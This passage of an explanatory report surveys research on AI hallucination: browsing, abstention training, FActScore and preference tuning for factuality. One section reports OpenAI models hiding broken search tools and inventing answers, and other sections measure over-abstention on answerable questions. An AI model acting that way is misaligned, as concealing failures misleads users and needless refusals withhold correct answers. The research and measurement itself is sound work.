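| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (short) or 16 (explanations) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Human-written answers to the short questions, paired with passages from Wikipedia, scored 83.5%. The tests were small, with 115 short questions and 121 explanations, and the margins of error are six to eight points. But the gain from picking among many answers is too large to be noise, and WebGPT also improved with this method.

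GopherCite could also abstain. The trained model always answered, but the system replaced the answer with "I don't know" if the reward model's score fell below a chosen threshold. When the system attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its short answers and more than 80% of its explanations were plausible and supported. The reward model's score separated good answers from bad ones better than the probability the language model assigned to its own answer. A separate reward model can thus provide a usable measure of confidence even when training on preferences has distorted the language model's own.

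The higher percentages don't count the good answers that the system withholds. If it attempts all of 100 short questions, it gives about 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. If it attempts 70 and gets 90% right, it gives 63 good answers and 7 bad ones. It therefore withholds 17 good answers and 13 bad ones, so more than half of its abstentions are over-abstentions. If unsupported answers count as wrong, the net score (good answers minus bad ones) falls from 60 to 56. Abstaining raises the score only if the penalty for a bad answer is more than 1.3 times the credit for a good one. Abstention helps more when a system is weaker to begin with, as it is on explanations, where it withholds about 19 bad answers and 11 good ones and the net score rises from 34 to 42.

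### GPT-5 with and without browsing

By 2025, ChatGPT browsed the web by default, but many programs that used OpenAI's models did not enable browsing. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 to browse well and to make fewer errors when answering without browsing. It compared gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before answering, with o3, and compared the faster gpt-5-main with GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the results on prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations.

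| Model | Claim error rate | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

All four models could browse, so web access cannot explain the differences between them, although the newer models may have used it better. The last column helps show whether the newer models simply said less. Combining the averages gives about 1.1 false claims per answer for o3 and 0.3 for gpt-5-thinking, which also made about 0.5 fewer correct claims. That is a good tradeoff, whether it came from better knowledge or from leaving out uncertain claims. The tradeoff was worse for gpt-5-main, which made about 0.4 fewer false claims per answer than GPT-4o but also 0.9 fewer correct ones.

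The 25% disagreement between OpenAI's automated grader and its human checkers is larger than any of these claim error rates, so the absolute rates are uncertain. Comparisons between models are more reliable because the same grader marked them all. The grader also searches the web, so even if it read every page perfectly, it would mark a false claim as true if it found the same mistaken page that misled the model.

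OpenAI measured the effect of browsing on two public prompt sets. LongFact asks for detailed answers about broad concepts or specific objects, such as people and places, and FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. The table combines OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*; the latter has no results for gpt-5-main or GPT-4o. Each cell gives the claim error rate without browsing, then with it.

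| Model | Concepts | Objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% → 0.6% | 1.8% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% → 0.9% | 3.1% → 1.9% | 7.8% → 2.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |
| gpt-5-main | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |

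Browsing helped most with biographies, where it cut the error rate by roughly three-quarters for both o3 and gpt-5-thinking. It helped much less with broad concepts, where o4-mini's error rate rose. One would expect this pattern if browsing mainly supplies arbitrary facts, such as dates and places of birth, that a model cannot infer from other facts.

Training can make as large a difference as browsing. Without the web, gpt-5-thinking had a lower error rate on biographies than o3 had with it. But its improvement over o3 was large partly because o3 made so many errors. Without browsing, o3 made errors in 24.2% of its biographical claims, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason before answering. Compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-thinking's error rate without browsing was about a third lower on biographies and slightly higher on concepts and objects.

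A low error rate in long answers also does not mean that a model knows most facts, because the model can choose which details to mention, as in a biography. SimpleQA's short questions each require a specific fact, and without web access gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of them wrongly, compared with 46% for o3.

An outside test also found that GPT-5 did worse without web access. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do* quotes a Nature report on the test, in which Akari Asai of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had GPT-5 answer open-ended computer-science questions from the research literature. With web access, GPT-5 scored 55% for correctness, which was judged partly by whether its citations supported its statements. Human experts scored 54%, and OpenScholar, the institute's own system, scored 57%.

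### Wrong pages and unsupported claims

A model that relies on a web page can repeat the page's mistakes. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, WebGPT answered that the power of thought can make wishes come true. Nakano and colleagues had told trainers to value trustworthy sources. They suspect the model failed on this TruthfulQA question because the benchmark's questions differ from those it was trained on. WebGPT also tended to accept a question's assumptions, so a user whose question contains a false assumption may get an answer with references that support it.

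GopherCite had more trouble with TruthfulQA. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as plausible and supported. Across the benchmark, they rated 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were true and informative, barely more than the 21.2% for Gopher without search. The share of answers that were true, whether or not they were informative, fell from 31.0% for Gopher to 22.4% for GopherCite, because Gopher sometimes gave an evasive reply that counted as true and GopherCite almost never did.

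Menick and colleagues attribute part of this failure to the task. Hardly anyone writes a page explaining that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model that answers truthfully has nothing to quote. A list of approved websites would not solve the problem, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list covers every subject. A model can also mislead with accurate quotations from a respectable page, for example by citing one study and leaving out several that failed to replicate it. Trainers who see only the chosen passage cannot notice the omission, so training rewards the model for finding convincing passages, even if they are unrepresentative. Both teams suggest debate, in which a second model looks for evidence against the claim, but neither tested it.

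In other cases the page is right but the claim goes beyond it. Asked on what day the pubs ran dry in "9-3", a poem about a rugby match that New Zealand lost, GopherCite answered "Saturday 17th March, 1977" and quoted lines of the poem that contain no date. The quotation was genuine, but GopherCite made up the date. The 17th of March 1977 was a Thursday, and Llanelli had won the match in October 1972. A user who glances at such an answer may trust it more because a real source appears beside it. Nakano and colleagues warned of this danger because WebGPT's citations made it look more authoritative than GPT-3.

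Legal research is a good test of whether better documents prevent hallucination, since the leading tools search databases of real cases and statutes. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested three of these tools on more than 200 legal questions for *Hallucination-Free?*. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, a broader definition than one limited to false statements. By that measure, the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. Retrieval reduced errors, but by much less than the vendors had promised in some of their advertising. A tool can find a real case and still misstate what the court decided, or apply it in a jurisdiction where it has no force. Newer models have since replaced the ones those products used.

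Questions about news are harder because the facts keep changing. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common fault, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. The 20% is closer to a hallucination rate than the 45%, which also covers faults such as missing context. The broadcasters collected the answers before OpenAI released GPT-5. They also judged sources more strictly than OpenAI's grader, which checked whether claims were true but not whether the cited page supported them.

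### Answers after a failed search

Earlier OpenAI models often invented information when a tool, such as a browser, was unreliable, instead of reporting the problem. To train gpt-5-thinking not to do this, OpenAI disabled tools or made them return error codes, then rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. In a test with broken browsing tools, OpenAI classified 11% of gpt-5-thinking's responses as deceptive, compared with 61% of o3's. The test closely resembles the training, so the result shows that OpenAI could correct this behavior but is weaker evidence about other kinds of failure.

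A year later, the problem was still severe in one of OpenAI's leading models. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally require a search, disabled the search tool, and counted how often the final message failed to mention that search was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it in 77.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 1.6%. When OpenAI instead gave Astra a simulated time budget, ranging from four minutes to a year, its rate was 2.5% to 3.3%.

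When Astra launched on September 3, OpenAI reported only a tenfold gap between the two models, while these later figures imply a nearly fiftyfold gap. OpenAI slightly updated the test on September 22, which may explain part of the difference. Other GPT-6 models also improved, but unevenly. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was nearly 16 times GPT-6 Sol's, while GPT-5.6 Luna's was only about three times GPT-6 Luna's.

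These percentages do not form a trend with the GPT-5 results because OpenAI was counting different things. A model would fail the newer test if it answered correctly from memory but didn't mention the broken tool, and would pass if it admitted the search failed and then invented a date. OpenAI also ran the newer test without the instructions against such deception that it includes in its products, so users of those products probably encounter the behavior less often.

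## Teaching a model to say it does not know, 2022 to 2025

Browsing cannot supply every missing fact, because a search may find nothing relevant. A model should then abstain, but abstention helps only if the model mostly declines questions that it would get wrong. A model that declined half of all questions at random would lose half of its correct answers along with half of its errors. From 2022 onward, researchers looked for signs that models can tell which questions they would get wrong, and then tried to train them to decline those questions.

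### Signs of ignorance inside a model

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested how well Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters could judge their own answers. A model answered a question, then read its answer and judged whether it was true or false. The researchers used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the largest model's confidence was reasonably well calibrated, and the answers it rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall. Its judgments of short answers improved further when it saw five of its own attempts before judging one of them. Without worked examples, its confidence stayed close to 50% for most answers, so it was little use for deciding when to abstain.

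In the second kind of test, the model predicted its chance of answering a question correctly before it answered. To train it, the team had it answer each question in TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and ten labeled "I don't know", so a prediction of two-thirds gave the lowest loss.

The table shows how well the largest model predicted which questions it could answer. Each figure is the chance that the model assigned a higher prediction to a question it usually got right than to one it usually got wrong. Guessing would score 50%.

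| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, passages and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 86% | 87% |
| Arithmetic | 93% | 99% |
| Completing a passage | 61% | 85% |
| Writing Python functions | 69% | 88% |
| Math word problems | 62% | 75% |

The signal carried over from trivia to other tasks, though weakly to some, and calibration carried over less well. On the passages, the model trained only on trivia gave nearly every question a low probability of being answered correctly, so a developer who had it abstain below 50% would have lost most of its correct answers.

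The predictions may also reflect how hard a question is for models in general, rather than what this model has learned. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each predicted its own success slightly better than the other's.

Preference-based fine-tuning can distort a model's confidence without destroying the information in it. Kadavath and colleagues found that Anthropic's models became badly calibrated after RLHF, as OpenAI later found with GPT-4. Dividing the logarithms of the model's probabilities by 2.5, which turns odds of 1,000 to 1 into about 16 to 1, largely fixed the problem on three tests. Kadavath's team warned that such a simple correction might not work after heavier training.

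In 2025 Anthropic looked for the mechanism by tracing how patterns of activity inside Claude affect one another as it writes. According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a "can't answer" response is active by default, and patterns that respond to familiar names suppress it. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan therefore gets an answer, while a question about an unknown person gets a refusal. This can go wrong when the model recognizes a name but doesn't have the requested fact. A moderately well-known name, such as that of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal, and the model may then invent the missing detail. Anthropic proposed this as a cause of many hallucinations.

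### Schulman's argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained in his talk *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) why ordinary fine-tuning might teach models to hallucinate. As The Decoder reported, he distinguished wrong guesses from errors of "pattern completion", in which a model fails to express its uncertainty, accepts a false premise or continues a mistake it has already made. His argument about fine-tuning has five steps:

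1. After pretraining, a model contains something like a graph of facts, some of which it holds more firmly than others.
2. Supervised fine-tuning on a small set of examples adds few facts to the graph. It mainly teaches the model how to turn the contents into answers.
3. If an example answer contains a fact that the graph lacks, the model learns to state details it has no basis for.
4. If an example answer is "I don't know" but the graph contains the fact, the model learns to withhold what it knows.
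5. The trainer who writes the examples cannot see the graph, and every model has a different one.

A true answer can therefore be good training data for one model and harmful for another. Schulman concluded that imitation alone could not solve the problem and that reinforcement learning could help, because it scores answers the model itself produces. But his premises also allow another solution, in which a developer first tests which facts a particular model has learned and then writes example answers to match.

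### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

When Schulman gave his talk, the third step was a conjecture, which others had also proposed. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested it on a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family. They used short questions about places, people, companies and other subjects, such as "Who founded Science of Mind?" To find out which answers the model knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, or 170 answers in all. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

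- Highly known: the most probable answer was right all ten times.
- Maybe known: it was right some of the time.
- Weakly known: it was never right, but at least one random sample was.
- Unknown: none of the 170 answers was right.

The unknown group made up 36% of the questions. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size drawn from different groups, then tested them on new questions. The table gives accuracy both at the point where the model did best on a separate set of questions, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and after 50 passes.

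| Training questions | All test questions, best point | All, 50 passes | Highly known, best point | Highly known, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The model trained for 50 passes on unknown facts got barely half of the highly known questions right, although it had answered them reliably before fine-tuning. These models did not abstain, so they gave wrong answers to the questions they could no longer answer correctly. The best training data were facts that the model sometimes got right, presumably because training on them helped it retrieve knowledge it held less firmly.

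Across datasets that mixed known and unknown facts, a simple equation described most of the variation in accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

If the model memorized unknown facts amounting to a tenth of the training set, its accuracy fell by about 0.8 points, while the same number of known facts raised it by about 0.7 points. Memorizing unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of questions that were missing from the training data, though by less than half as much. For example, learning where obscure towns are located could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

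The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the best stopping point, it had memorized few of the unknown facts, and removing unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference. The harm thus came mostly from memorizing unknown facts rather than from encountering them. Developers can limit it by stopping training early, although this is harder when they train on many tasks with different best stopping points.

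These results support Schulman's third step but do not show how the harm occurs. The model might learn to invent details, or the new facts might interfere with the old ones, and accuracy scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence for interference, in which a newly learned answer becomes more probable even in unrelated contexts.

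Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, came closer to isolating a learned habit. They reasoned that a model cannot easily learn the individual answers to unfamiliar questions, but can reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. The best such "blind guess" is the probability distribution *P* over answers that minimizes

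Σ loss(*P*, *s*ᵢ)

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples and *s*ᵢ is the answer given for example *i*. The guess is the same for every unfamiliar question, and Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would fall back on it.

They tested this by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, while those to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D. On new questions it knew well, the model favored the correct letter. As questions became less familiar, its answers drifted toward half B and half C. A model trained on evenly spread answers drifted toward an even split. This is good evidence that models learn how to guess from their unfamiliar examples, because interference between facts would not produce this pattern.

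Kang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on three versions of TriviaQA. They measured how unfamiliar a question was by counting how many of the original model's 12 attempts at it were wrong.

- With the true answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, it increasingly said "I don't know" instead.
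- With the same number of "I don't know" answers assigned at random, it declined about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

The random version supports Schulman's fourth step, because it trained the model to decline questions it could answer. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the chat version of the same model on labels that reflected its own knowledge, and it wrongly declined 19.2% of test questions. When they used labels made for Mistral and Baichuan, two other companies' models, the figure rose to 27.7% and 36.4% respectively. Those datasets also contained more "I don't know" labels, so the mismatch between the labels and the model's knowledge may explain only part of the increase.

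### Labeling questions by what the model can answer

Several teams based a training method on this diagnosis. They asked a model a set of questions, checked its answers, and built a dataset to train it to answer the questions it could and abstain on the rest.

Suppose a model attempts a question ten times and gets it right seven times. If the cutoff is five correct attempts, the developer labels the question "answer" and uses one of the correct attempts as the training example. If the cutoff is eight, the developer labels it "abstain" and uses "I don't know" instead. Supervised fine-tuning on thousands of such examples teaches the model to answer or abstain in the same way on new questions.

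To see the effect of the cutoff, imagine 100 questions. The model gets 30 of them right on all ten attempts, 20 on eight attempts, 20 on six, 15 on two, and 15 on none. If it learned the labels perfectly and then faced each question once, the expected results would be:

| Correct attempts needed to answer | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Over-abstentions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cutoff | 100 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 22 |
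| 2 of 10 | 85 | 61 | 24 | 0 | 37 |
| 6 of 10 | 70 | 58 | 12 | 3 | 46 |
| 8 of 10 | 50 | 46 | 4 | 15 | 42 |
| 10 of 10 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 31 | 30 |

Raising the cutoff from six to eight avoids 8 wrong answers but loses 12 correct ones. The net score is highest at six because answering a question raises the score, on average, when the model is more than 50% likely to be right, and this holds for every question it still answers. If nine points were deducted for each wrong answer, the strictest cutoff would score highest, with 30 points against 10 for a cutoff of eight.

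In practice, ten attempts give only an estimate of how often the model answers a question correctly. A model with a 90% chance of being right on each attempt will get all ten right 35% of the time, so it will still make errors on some questions that pass the strictest cutoff.

The main method in *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) tests the model only once on each question. It keeps the reference answer in every training example and adds "I am sure" if the model's answer matched it or "I am unsure" if it did not. The user gets a warning with the answer, but the model still trains on facts it lacks, which by Schulman's argument encourages hallucination. A variant replaces the answers to failed questions with statements such as "It is impossible to know." Another version identifies uncertain questions without reference answers, by asking each question ten times and adding "I am unsure"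 to the half with the most varied answers. However, a model that repeats the same mistake ten times will look certain.

In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) had the model attempt each question ten times and labeled the question "answer" if even one attempt was correct. They also tried other methods that retain more information about how many attempts were correct. In one, the example answer begins by stating a confidence level, such as about 90%. In another, all ten attempts become training examples, with a refusal replacing each wrong one, so a question with nine correct attempts appears nine times with an answer and once with a refusal.

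At the other extreme, Cheng and colleagues counted a question as known only if the model answered it correctly in all ten attempts. They added fine-tuning with DPO, using pairs that favored a correct answer over "I don't know" for known questions and "I don't know" over a wrong answer for unknown ones. They also trained one model on datasets with ten different cutoffs for what counted as known, and stated a matching confidence level in the prompt for each. Users could then make this model more or less cautious by changing the stated level, without retraining it.

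Meta used a similar procedure for its Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) calls it knowledge probing:

1. Take a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
3. Sample several answers from Llama 3.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether the answers agree with the passage and how informative they are.
5. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, use a refusal as the training example.

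The procedure can run on a large scale because trainers do not have to write questions or check answers. But the pretraining text may be wrong, so Meta added a small set of labeled examples on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common. Meta did not publish separate figures for how many errors the procedure prevented or how many correct answers it also prevented.

### Correct answers given up

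Gekhman and colleagues tested abstention on a dataset in which half the facts were unknown to the model, replacing the answers to those questions with "I don't know". Their results and those of Zhang and colleagues make it possible to count gains and losses over all questions. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning on "I don't know" or similar statements. The *R-Tuning* figures come from a 13-billion-parameter model trained with the variant that replaces answers. ParaRel contains short factual questions, and MMLU is the multiple-choice exam that OpenAI used to test GPT-4's calibration. In the rows marked "new subjects", the training data contained no questions from the subjects tested.

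| Test | Correct | Wrong | Wrong answers avoided per correct answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | 43.0% → 36.3% | 57.0% → 22.4% | 5.1 |
| *R-Tuning*, ParaRel | 66.5% → 38.3% | 33.5% → 5.7% | 1.0 |
| *R-Tuning*, ParaRel, new subjects | 41.8% → 23.0% | 58.2% → 7.2% | 2.7 |
| *R-Tuning*, MMLU | 43.0% → 24.4% | 57.0% → 18.1% | 2.1 |
| *R-Tuning*, MMLU, new subjects | 51.2% → 32.5% | 48.8% → 15.8% | 1.8 |

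Abstention greatly reduced wrong answers in every test, but the number of correct answers lost varied. On familiar ParaRel subjects, the *R-Tuning* model lost slightly more correct answers than it avoided wrong ones, so its net score did not improve. One likely reason is that its labels were based on the model before fine-tuning, when it got only 41.5% of these questions right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 66.5%, so the labels would have trained the model to decline many questions that it could have learned to answer.

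Gekhman and colleagues also found that "I don't know" labels protected the model from harm caused by long training. After 50 passes, the ordinary model's accuracy had fallen from 43.0% to 38.8%. The abstaining model was still right on 61.8% of the questions it attempted, and the share it attempted had fallen only from 58.7% to 55.6%.

Yang and colleagues measured over-abstention with an "over-conservativeness score", the share of questions the original model answered correctly that the new model declines. Their "prudence score" is the share the new model declines of the questions that the original model failed and the new one still does not get right. On TriviaQA, simply telling a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that it could decline gave scores of 12.5% for over-conservativeness and 33.8% for prudence. Fine-tuning with the low cutoff improved both, to 9.9% and 47.7%. Training on all ten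 attempts raised prudence to 67.7%, but it also raised over-conservativeness to 15.9%. Since the original model got 73.7% of the questions right, the model trained on all ten attempts declined about 12 of every 100 questions that the original had been asked and had answered correctly.

The strict cutoff was a bigger drawback for Cheng and colleagues. After supervised fine-tuning, their model answered 28.6% of TriviaQA questions correctly and 6.0% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. It abstained unnecessarily on 19.2% of all questions, more than two-fifths of those it had previously answered correctly ten times out of ten. This figure is an undercount because the researchers labeled a question unknown, and counted a refusal as appropriate, even if the model had been right nine times out of ten.

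Preference-based fine-tuning recovered many of the lost answers. With DPO, correct answers rose from 28.6% to 39.3%, while appropriate refusals fell from 46.2% to 38.6%. DPO may have helped because its pairs marked "I don't know" as the worse response to a known question, whereas supervised fine-tuning only showed the model what to imitate. Using a larger model also helped. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the 70-billion-parameter model over-abstained on 10.8% of questions, although it answered 8.7% wrongly.

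### Abstention on new subjects

A model that has only learned which trivia questions are hard may not know when to abstain on other kinds of questions. On new ParaRel subjects in the *R-Tuning* experiments, the 13-billion-parameter model became more cautious, answering 30% of questions instead of 44%, and 76% of its answers were right. A 3-billion-parameter model continued to answer about as often as before, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 83% to 44%.

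Zhang and colleagues also asked questions that have no answer, such as why mice can catch cats, or how long an invented animal called a Leogoteo lives in the wild. The main version of their 13-billion-parameter model expressed uncertainty on 96% to 98% of them, compared with 2% to 12% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, these tests contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

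Yang and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which their model could not have seen, and collected another 1,000 that it already answered correctly. The model trained on all ten attempts declined 86.2% of the first set and 9.4% of the second. The low-cutoff version declined only 34.2% of the first set, slightly more than the 28.9% achieved with a prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers cut accuracy on the second set from 100% to 87.7%. About a quarter of those answers were ones the model could hardly have known, and the researchers suspected that training on them had caused the drop, for the reason Schulman had described.

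On a third set, drawn from real Google searches, the prudence score of the model trained on all ten attempts stayed about the same, but its over-conservativeness score rose from 15.9% to 24.4%, meaning that it declined nearly a quarter of the questions it had previously got right. Like the trivia-trained predictions of Kadavath and colleagues, its refusals still worked on new questions but were less accurate.

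Cheng and colleagues likewise reported that abstention carried over to Google search questions. Their main measure, which adds correct answers to appropriate refusals, rose from 61.5% with a prompt to 69.9% with supervised fine-tuning. However, they had labeled 75.4% of these questions unknown, so a model that always declined would have scored 75.4%, higher than any of their methods. The fine-tuned model was more useful than one that always declined, since it answered 15.9% of the questions correctly, but the prompted model answered 19.8% correctly. The harder the test set, the more this measure favors caution, even when caution leads to fewer correct answers.

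*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) compares a model's response to a direct question with its response when asked whether it knows the answer. One model correctly identified lignite as a brown, fibrous type of coal, but said it did not know when "Do you know the answer?" came first. On another question, it said it did not know when asked directly, but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. After training with ESMA, it named lignite both times and declined the other question both times. This consistency is useful because a developer could ask a model whether it knows something before letting it answer. It does not guarantee accuracy, because a model that declines a question both times is consistent even if it could have answered.

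Fine-tuning on "I don't know" has not made released models abstain reliably. In 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini still attempted nearly every SimpleQA question, and researchers have since tried to reward abstention directly.

Long answers are harder to handle because most of these methods attach one label to a whole question. A model asked for a biography may know the person's profession but not the birthday. The best response gives the profession and omits the date, since "I don't know" would leave out what the model does know. Kang and colleagues point out that training examples of such answers are expensive to collect, because each one must omit exactly what a particular model does not know. Rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones removes the need for these examples, but a person or an automated system must then check each claim.

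## Preference tuning with automated fact checks, 2023 to 2025

In ordinary preference-based fine-tuning, human trainers choose the better answer, but they often miss errors in confident prose. From 2023, several teams replaced the trainers' judgment with automated fact checks. A program splits each answer into factual claims, checks them against a source such as Wikipedia, and ranks the answers by the share of claims the source supports. The model generates the answers, so nobody has to write examples that match what it knows.

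### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the measure on which much of this work builds. They scored claims because whole sentences are too coarse a unit. Sentences in ChatGPT's biographies contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported claims with unsupported ones. For an answer *y*,

*f*(*y*) = supported claims in *y* / all claims in *y*

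A model's FActScore is the average of *f* over the prompts it does not decline. If unsupported claims count as false, the claim error rate is 100% minus the FActScore. The automated version works in three steps:

1. A language model rewrites the answer as a list of short statements, each with one piece of information. "Born in 1951 in Paris" becomes one claim about the year and another about the city.
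2. A search program finds the five passages in the person's Wikipedia article that best match each claim.
3. A language model reads the passages and judges the claim true or false.

Min and colleagues first paid annotators to check model-written biographies of 183 people, at about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity AI, which searches the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure, and claims late in a biography were wrong more often than early ones. Later models such as gpt-5-thinking do far better.

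### From sampled biographies to preference pairs

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used such scores as training data. They had a model write several biographies of the same person, scored each one, and paired them off. Suppose it writes four biographies of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, with these invented results:

| Biography | Claims | Supported | Score |
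|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| B | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| C | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| D | 8 | 7 | 87.5% |

Four biographies make six pairs. B and C tie, so that pair is discarded. In the other five, D ranks above A, B and C, and A ranks above B and C. The ranking depends only on the share of a biography's claims that are true, so D ranks first even though A and C contain more true claims.

Tian and colleagues sampled ten biographies for each of 296 people, which gives up to 13,320 pairs. They did the same with questions about 150 medical conditions. The model then learned from the pairs by direct preference optimization, for which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived this loss:

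loss = −log σ(β log(π(*y*₁ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₁ | *x*)) − β log(π(*y*₂ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₂ | *x*)))

- *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ the better answer and *y*₂ the worse one.
- π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability that a frozen copy from before this training gives to it. Their ratio shows how far training has raised or lowered the answer's probability.
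- β sets how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point. With a larger β, a smaller change in the ratios is enough to satisfy the loss.
- σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1, as in InstructGPT's reward model.

The formula comes from InstructGPT's objective. The best policy under that objective weights each answer's old probability by e^(*r*/β). Solving for the reward gives *r* = β log(π/π₀) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels when the reward model's loss subtracts one answer's reward from the other's, so Rafailov and colleagues could put the ratios directly into that loss and do without a reward model.

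When training starts, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the better biography ten times more probable and the worse one ten times less probable, the loss falls to 0.49. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order produce the largest corrections.

### Scoring with and without a reference

Tian and colleagues built the preference pairs in two ways. The reference-based version used FActScore to check claims against Wikipedia. In the reference-free version, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as what instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and a small Llama model answered it 20 times. If 16 answers agreed, the claim scored 0.8. This version costs less and works where no good reference exists, but it measures how consistently the model answers the question, not whether those answers match the claim. A biography that called Ma a flutist could score well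 on that point if the model nearly always answered "cello".

The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on people and conditions that were not in the training data. Llama-2-chat is Meta's assistant, trained on human preferences. ITI and DoLa change how a model produces words without retraining it. ITI shifts the model's internal activity toward patterns associated with true claims, and DoLa contrasts the predictions of different layers.

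| Method | Biographies: true / false claims | Claim error rate | Medical: true / false claims | Claim error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.2 / 5.2 | 29.9% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 36.5% |
| Llama-2-chat | 19.0 / 6.4 | 25.2% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 36.4% |
| ITI | 18.5 / 5.8 | 24.0% | 11.0 / 4.1 | 27.0% |
| DoLa | 13.4 / 5.8 | 30.4% | 9.7 / 4.4 | 31.0% |
| DPO, reference-based | 17.1 / 2.0 | 10.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 21.7% |
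| DPO, reference-free | 11.3 / 2.1 | 15.4% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 29.6% |

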